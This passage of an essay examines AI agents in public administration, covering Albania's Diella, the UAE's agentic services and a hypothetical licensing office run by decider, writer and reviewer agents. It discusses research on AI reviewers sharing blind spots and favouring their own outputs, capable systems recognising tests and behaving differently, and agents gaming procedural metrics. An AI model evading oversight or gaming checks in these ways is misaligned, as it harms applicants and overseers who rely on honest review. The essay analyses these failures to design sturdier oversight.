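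Officials have good reasons to want some privacy. They may find it easier to change their minds or ask a basic question about the software when nobody is watching. Most people would also learn nothing from the published code of a complex model. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) compared explaining an algorithm's decision with making the algorithm available for inspection, using a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more, though the effects differed between the two cases.

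These results suggest that a government that only wants acceptance should write good justifications and not bother with giving access to the system. But access lets an auditor discover that a justification is false. A few experts who can inspect the system may protect everybody, even if their access doesn't make the average person trust it more.

Cues like these work because people usually can't see the procedure itself, so they infer its quality from what they can see. Suppose half of all public bodies have an appeals process that works. Nine in ten of those publish a clear guide to appealing, but only three in ten of the others do. Out of 100 bodies, 45 good ones and 15 bad ones have a guide, so a citizen who sees a guide can reasonably be 75 percent confident that appeals work. Then language models make guides very easy to write, and nine in ten of the bad bodies publish one too, without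 improving their appeals process. Now 45 bodies of each kind have a guide, so a citizen who sees one should be only 50 percent confident, the same as before she saw it. If she hasn't noticed the change, she will still be 75 percent confident.

Diella's appearances provided many such cues, including a calm voice, national dress, a speech about duty and a nominal seat in the cabinet. A bidder cannot judge from these whether the scoring is fair.

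### Regulating for acceptance

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that regulators should pursue legitimacy as a goal separate from making AI safe and accurate. He uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, meaning whether the public perceives AI as legitimate. Social media companies gave people much of what they wanted, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules for speech, and even a perfectly benevolent AI could face the same crisis.

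Abiri distinguishes two ways law can help. Thin legality is law's outward forms, such as public rules, consistency and professional routines. He cites Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that these forms raised perceived legitimacy among people in China, even for censorship of online speech and even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. The effect was smaller than that of Tyler's cues. Under thick legality, a political community writes the rules itself, in institutions it already recognises, and can demand reasons and challenge decisions.

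He derives three principles for lawmakers. Integration means setting the rules for an AI system in institutions that people already see as representing them. Familiarity means publishing rules and reasons in a form that people in that country know how to read, with a record of every change. Contestation means a credible review by an impartial reviewer, with a deadline and remedies that correct both the individual result and the rule behind it, the second of which Robodebt's claimants lacked.

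Albania's arrangement looks weak by this standard. A statute could state what Diella may do in a tender, which decisions it may not take part in, who can overrule it and how a bidder gets reasons. The two decrees only made the prime minister responsible for Diella. Abiri uses "familiar" to mean something closer to the reasoned written decision that a bidder's lawyer would expect from a procurement office than to Diella's folk costume.

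The problem with Abiri's proposal is its goal. If regulators judge their success by whether people accept AI, the easiest way to succeed is to provide the cues. Abiri recognises this danger, which he calls "legitimacy-washing", but thinks it will fail because visible legal forms reduce acceptance when people recognise them as theatre. However, the losers' consent study suggests that people often don't recognise it.

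His best argument is that a fair procedure can't work without some trust. A bidder who believes the Public Procurement Commission is corrupt won't pay a lawyer to complain to it, and the Commission can't correct errors that nobody brings to it. Acceptance therefore matters, but a regulator shouldn't use it as the main measure of success. A regulator could publish how many bidders challenged Diella's recommendations, how many challenges succeeded, and whether AKSHI then changed the system. If few bidders complained, a survey could help show whether they thought the tenders were fair or thought complaining was pointless.

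## Public bodies staffed by many AI agents

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is giving many AI systems the work of clerks and auditors, which will affect far more decisions than Albania's move to give one AI system a minister's title. The UAE's systems are agents, meaning they can carry out a series of steps towards a goal with little supervision, such as checking a lease and then renewing a licence. If agents can replace clerks one at a time, a government could eventually replace a whole office, including the people who hear complaints about it.

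### What the UAE has announced and what it runs

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* (2026) quotes his claim that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time". The strategy his Cabinet approved in November is vaguer. It aims for "models supported by Agentic AI" across half of government operations, according to the state news agency WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). An office might meet that description if its staff only used an agent to find documents. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a finance company's chief information officer, says he thinks 50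 percent is achievable if AI-assisted services count, but that problems of trust and accountability still limit full autonomy in complex areas.

Some services already run without staff. The UAE labour ministry says that automation and AI completed about 13 million transactions without human intervention between January and 10 December 2025. Gulf News' *UAE labour market* reports that one of the ministry's systems checks passports, contracts and photographs for work permits, and has cut review time from about ten minutes to less than one. In July 2026 the emirate of Ajman used an AI agent to renew a trade licence. The National's *Ajman uses agentic AI to renew trade licence in UAE government first* (2026) describes a system that notifies the owner before her licence expires, guides her through renewing her lease if necessary, and then renews the licence.

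The four federal agents launched in May do less on their own. WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid attends national retreat showcasing projects* (2026) mostly describes them as helping staff with procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Mira, an assistant that will connect people to all federal services, is due in March 2027.

The UAE government is still developing its system for AI-assisted lawmaking. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary-general, said in November that the system would link legislation to court rulings, public services and public opinion, find gaps in the law, and propose drafts for specialists to review. She hopes to offer it to public bodies next year and to speed up lawmaking by as much as 70 percent, according to Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026). Under a government white paper from January, humans remain in charge of every critical decision, according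 to WAM's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). But if a law takes three months instead of ten, people will have less time to object to it unless the government sets time aside for them.

Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, described safeguards for the agents in October. Every federal agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and people and AI systems audit the logs. The government has excluded about 30 percent of services because mistakes there would be too harmful. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI 'control tower' as agents set to run government services* also quotes him calling it "a red line" if an agent will affect someone's livelihood. That is hard to reconcile with automating work permits, since people need them to earn a living. The government could respect the red line by letting agents approve applications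 and leaving refusals to people, but it is unclear who refuses applications now.

### A licensing office with no clerks

None of these plans describes an agency run entirely by AI agents, but suppose a licensing office uses one agent to decide applications (the decider), another to write letters explaining the decisions (the writer), and a third to hear appeals (the reviewer). The office has a human director, but no human handles a file. A tailor applies to renew her licence, and the decider refuses because it can't find a valid lease. Her landlord had registered the new lease but misspelled her name.

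When one agent decides an application and another writes the refusal letter, the letter may give the applicant the wrong reason. If the writing agent receives only her file and the word "refused", it has to infer what would justify a refusal. It might cite an unpaid fine, and she would pay it and be refused again. A human official who rationalises her own decision at least took part in making it, which the writing agent did not. To avoid this, the office could have the deciding agent record its reason before it decides, and limit the writing agent to putting that reason into plain language. A third agent could then receive the reason and the file, but not the outcome, and assess whether the reason is enough for a refusal. This would catch letters that don't support the decision, but not a reason that the deciding agent made up.

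Al Hammadi uses a similar example, in which an agent processes a trade licence application and issues the licence. She says the applicant must get fair treatment, know who is responsible, and be able to object to a wrong or biased decision.

An agent can help someone find out who is responsible, but it can't take on the responsibility, because it has nothing to lose. Albania's Constitutional Court left responsibility with the competent officials, and Al Olama says an institution is responsible if an agent it deploys harms a citizen. In the licensing office, the responsible person is the director. She can't know every file, but she can answer for which agents she chose, how many wrong refusals she tolerates, and how much she spends on checks. She also needs to answer to somebody independent. The UAE's new AI and Data Authority is supposed to make federal bodies comply with its standards, but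 it reports to the Cabinet that set the 50 percent target. Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority* names Al Olama as the Authority's chair.

Agents can't supply equal participation among themselves, because it concerns people's say over the rules. They can collect tailors' opinions about a draft licensing law, but that gives the tailors no control over it. The UAE's rulers are unelected, and its Federal National Council only advises on legislation. A tailor there could get a perfect hearing about her lease and still have no vote on whether tailors should need a licence.

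### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Contestability looks more promising. The reviewer doesn't get tired, has no colleagues to protect, and could read the tailor's appeal within a minute. If it found that the decider mishandles misspelled names, it could also have every similar refusal decided again that night, whereas Robodebt's tribunal could only correct the case in front of it. These advantages only help if the reviewer detects the mistake.

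Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

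Models also overrate work that resembles their own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. This preference grew stronger as the researchers trained the models to recognise their own writing. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Shashwat Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that a model acting as judge also favoured other models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

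Some of this favouritism may be deserved, because a good model's own answer is often the best one. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), using mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers could be checked. Stronger models' preference for their own answers was mostly justified, but when a strong model had answered wrongly, it was especially likely to prefer its wrong answer. Having models reason at length before judging reduced the problem.

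None of these experiments involved a real appeal, and newer models may behave differently. But appeals are supposed to correct the decider's mistakes, so shared errors do the most damage there. Suppose the decider wrongly refuses 1,000 applications and all 1,000 applicants appeal. If a reviewer whose errors are independent of the decider's misses 10 percent of the mistakes, 100 wrongful refusals stand. If a reviewer that tends to make the same errors as the decider misses 60 percent, 600 stand.

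Adding reviewers helps only if they are independent. One possible reason the reviewer misses 600 of the 1,000 mistakes is that it can't detect about 556 of them at all and misses 10 percent of the other 444. Another reviewer with the same blind spots would also miss those 556.

| Reviewers who examine each appeal | Mistakes left if errors are independent | Mistakes left if blind spots are shared |
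|---|---|---|
| One | 100 | 600 |
| Two | 10 | 560 |
| Three | 1 | 556 |

The weaker appeals process would also make the office look better. If the 1,000 mistakes were among 20,000 refusals, and neither reviewer reversed a correct refusal, the independent reviewer would overturn 900 refusals, or 4.5 percent, and the other would overturn 400, or 2 percent. A director could publish the lower figure as evidence that her office rarely makes mistakes.

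Buying the reviewer from a different company would help somewhat, but Kim's results suggest it wouldn't be enough. The UAE's shared platform, FedAI, could help by offering public bodies a choice of models. It could also hurt, because they will be able to share solutions to save money, as Gokulan reports in *UAE's next AI leap*. If ten ministries adopt the same faulty document checker, they will all refuse the same people.

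Using different evidence probably makes a reviewer more independent than running it on a different model does. The reviewer could ask the landlord for the lease instead of searching the same register for the same misspelled name. The office could also plant known mistakes among the appeals and count how many the reviewer catches.

People could also check a random sample, even in a very large system. One percent of the labour ministry's 13 million transactions is 130,000 files. At ten minutes per file, checking them would take about 21,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 13 people. The auditors couldn't help most tailors individually, but they could discover that the office has a problem with names.

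### Staff who can say no

Even if AI agents made fewer mistakes than clerks, a government that replaced its clerks with them would lose people who can refuse an order, leak it to a newspaper or resign. In September 1972 John Dean, President Nixon's counsel, gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax service, a list of hundreds of people who supported Nixon's election opponent and asked him to investigate them. Walters showed the list to the Treasury secretary, George Shultz, who told him to do nothing. Dean needed Walters's cooperation, but Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to Congress.

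A state that depends on its employees has to keep enough of them willing to work, so it has to pay them, give them some justification for its orders, and avoid orders that too many of them would find shameful. The UAE's federal government has about 80,000 employees. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, says in WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026) that AI doesn't replace people but gives them more time to create. If he is right, these employees can still constrain the government by refusing to work, but they lose that power if the work can go on without them.

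*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve human interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people's work. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over more of what they do, the government has less reason to act on what they want, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People could keep the right to vote but lose much of the bargaining power that makes rulers respect the result.

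They also argue that losses in one part of society speed up losses in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Competition makes this process hard to stop, because an institution that insists on human workers may fall behind one that doesn't. Al Olama reasoned similarly in May when he warned that governments slow to adopt agents would face a widening capability gap.

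One objection is that human staff have often been a poor safeguard. Some Centrelink employees complained about Robodebt, and nothing happened. Dictators have usually found staff willing to carry out their orders. Staff can also use their power against the law. In 2015 Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples after the US Supreme Court had ruled that they could marry. A critic of Kulveit and colleagues could add that elections, courts and newspapers restrain governments without relying on staff to disobey.

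I would put less weight on that last point, since somebody also has to carry out a court's order or hand over power after an election.

 

The safeguard probably works best against rare and blatant abuses, like Nixon's enemies list, and worst against ordinary bad policies that most officials can tolerate.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Perhaps designers could build some of this resistance into the agents. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents refuse to break the law even when the person in charge orders them to. They warn of "AI henchmen" that would obey any order, and think the danger is greatest when agents exercise government power. A law-following agent would have refused to investigate Nixon's opponents.

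An agent trained to refuse unlawful orders might not have refused to run Robodebt. The proposal that officials sent to Cabinet didn't mention income averaging, and they could have kept their lawyers' doubts about it from an agent too. Refusing unlawful orders is also little protection against a ruler who can change the law. Somebody has to decide how the agent interprets unclear laws. If the company that trained the agent decides, it gains a veto over an elected government, but if the government decides, it can train the agent not to refuse.

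Identical agents also lack the variety of human staff. Suppose 1,000 officials learn of an illegal order, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one leaks it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99 percent. If 1,000 copies of one agent all respond the same way, the chance of a leak is still 1 percent. Real officials' decisions aren't independent, because they share fears and loyalties, but officials differ more than copies do.

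In a more modest design, the agent would stop and send a disputed order to a court or auditor outside the ministry. A human judge or auditor would decide whether the order is lawful, and the agent would only report it. The minister must not be able to turn off this reporting without the judge or auditor noticing.

### Judging an office that has no single purpose

Suppose the licensing office trains its decider to match past decisions, its writer to reduce complaints, and its reviewer to close appeals quickly. Together, these agents might wear down applicants who write badly, because the letters discourage them from complaining and the reviewer dismisses unclear appeals. No agent has this goal and nobody designed the office to do it, so asking what the office is trying to achieve would not reveal the problem.

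There may be no collective public preference to compare the office's results with, as the committee's deadlock over buses, roads and refunds showed. A procedural standard requires that the people governed by the office be able to trace, challenge and reverse its decisions. The applicants who gave up would not get a reversal, whatever anyone had intended.

Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling make a related argument in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They would align AI with principles that result from a fair process. In the licensing office, for example, tailors, landlords and customers might help decide how much proof of a lease to demand. Gabriel and Keeling argue that it is not enough for an AI system to follow its user's intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless, because neither standard accounts for the need to justify what the system does to everyone it affects, when those people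 hold different values.

The problem here comes from how the agents work together, so fair principles for each agent are not enough. An auditor would have to test the whole office, perhaps by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in how well they are written and comparing the results after appeal. The agents may also change after people have agreed on the principles, so the agreement can't replace a continuing right to object.

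Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, helps to explain whom people should be able to trace a decision to. He studies algorithmic intermediaries, computational systems that connect people and actively shape how they deal with one another, such as social media, search engines and software that monitors warehouse workers. These systems can observe a relationship and intervene in it as it happens. Lazar holds that a relationship between a person and a bot is, so far, really one with the people who design or deploy the bot, though he thinks generative AI might change this. On that view, the tailor's refusal should be traced past the decider to the people who designed or deployed it.

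An intermediary can also exercise power without refusing anybody. WAM's *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026) describes OneClick, an assistant in the Ajman free zones that helps investors define a business, recommends activities and packages, and takes them through to a licence. If an assistant like this steered women towards cheaper packages, each would get the licence she asked for and have nothing to appeal. Detecting the pattern would require records of what it recommended to everybody. Mira could have this kind of influence over every federal service.

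People must be able to reverse the decision to use agents. If nobody in a licensing office has processed an application in ten years, parliament can still vote to switch the agents off, but that would stop all licensing. The office could keep this option open by always having people handle a small share of the applications.

### When disclosure stops helping

Tracing assumes that someone outside the office can understand its records. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that this gets harder as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. He compares six arrangements for governing AI, from American sentencing tools to the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies. The sentencing tool COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, so a court could fix much of the problem by ordering disclosure. But more capable systems may recognise a test and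 behave differently during it. Opacity becomes self-referential when the governed system is part of the process that governs it.

The licensing office has this problem if its auditor is another AI system. Even if the public demanded the audit and received a long, clear report, the disclosure wouldn't show whether the auditor had missed what the reviewer missed. The problem is milder for the UAE's control tower, where AI systems do some of the auditing and people do the rest.

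Rost asks six questions about each arrangement, covering legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or stop the system, freedom from domination, local control and resilience. For domination, he uses Pettit's test of whether affected people can effectively challenge decisions. Legitimacy and freedom from domination came under strain more consistently than the ability to correct a system or the resilience of the arrangement. This makes sense because an overseer can shut down a system without understanding it, but has to follow its reasoning to judge its justifications.

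The evidence for the pattern is thin, as Rost acknowledges. He rated all six cases himself, using a framework he had developed. The arrangements for the most capable systems also include the weakest institutions, so capability may not cause the strain. His argument still gives a good reason to keep some checks that don't rely on the agents' own records. An auditor who understands little about the decider can still phone the landlord and find out whether the tailor had a lease.

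### Passing every test and governing badly

The main objection to this approach is that an office could pass every procedural test and still govern badly. Suppose an elected parliament, after an open debate, requires every tailor to have a workshop of at least 40 square metres. The agents apply the rule perfectly. Each refusal gives the true reason, human auditors confirm the measurements, and anyone whose workshop measures 41 square metres wins her appeal. Rents rise, half the tailors close, and clothes are no safer or better made.

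Such a rule could do more harm if agents enforced it than if human inspectors did. An inspector might let a shop of 39 square metres stay open, or take so long to reach most shops that parliament would notice the first closures and change its mind. Agents could close all the shops in a week, and the tailors might then have to wait four years to vote for a different parliament.

A pure proceduralist can consistently answer that the rule is legitimate but bad, and that legitimacy is not meant to guarantee good policy. That answer offers the tailors little. Estlund and Peter can say more, because their mixed views also require a procedure to tend, to some degree, to reach good decisions. An instrumentalist would go further and say that the tests have value only if offices that pass them do better over time.

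The objection is harder to answer if the office trains its agents on the tests themselves. An office that rewards its agents for quick replies, clear letters and few successful appeals will probably get all three, whether or not it treats applicants fairly. Nobody can tell from the procedural tests alone whether they still measure what they were designed to measure, so someone has to look at results too. Parliament could require the agents to stop if refusals double within a month, and have people decide applications until it finds out why refusals rose. In the tailors' case, the agents would have stopped while most of the shops were still open, giving the tailors time to argue against the rule before they lost their businesses.
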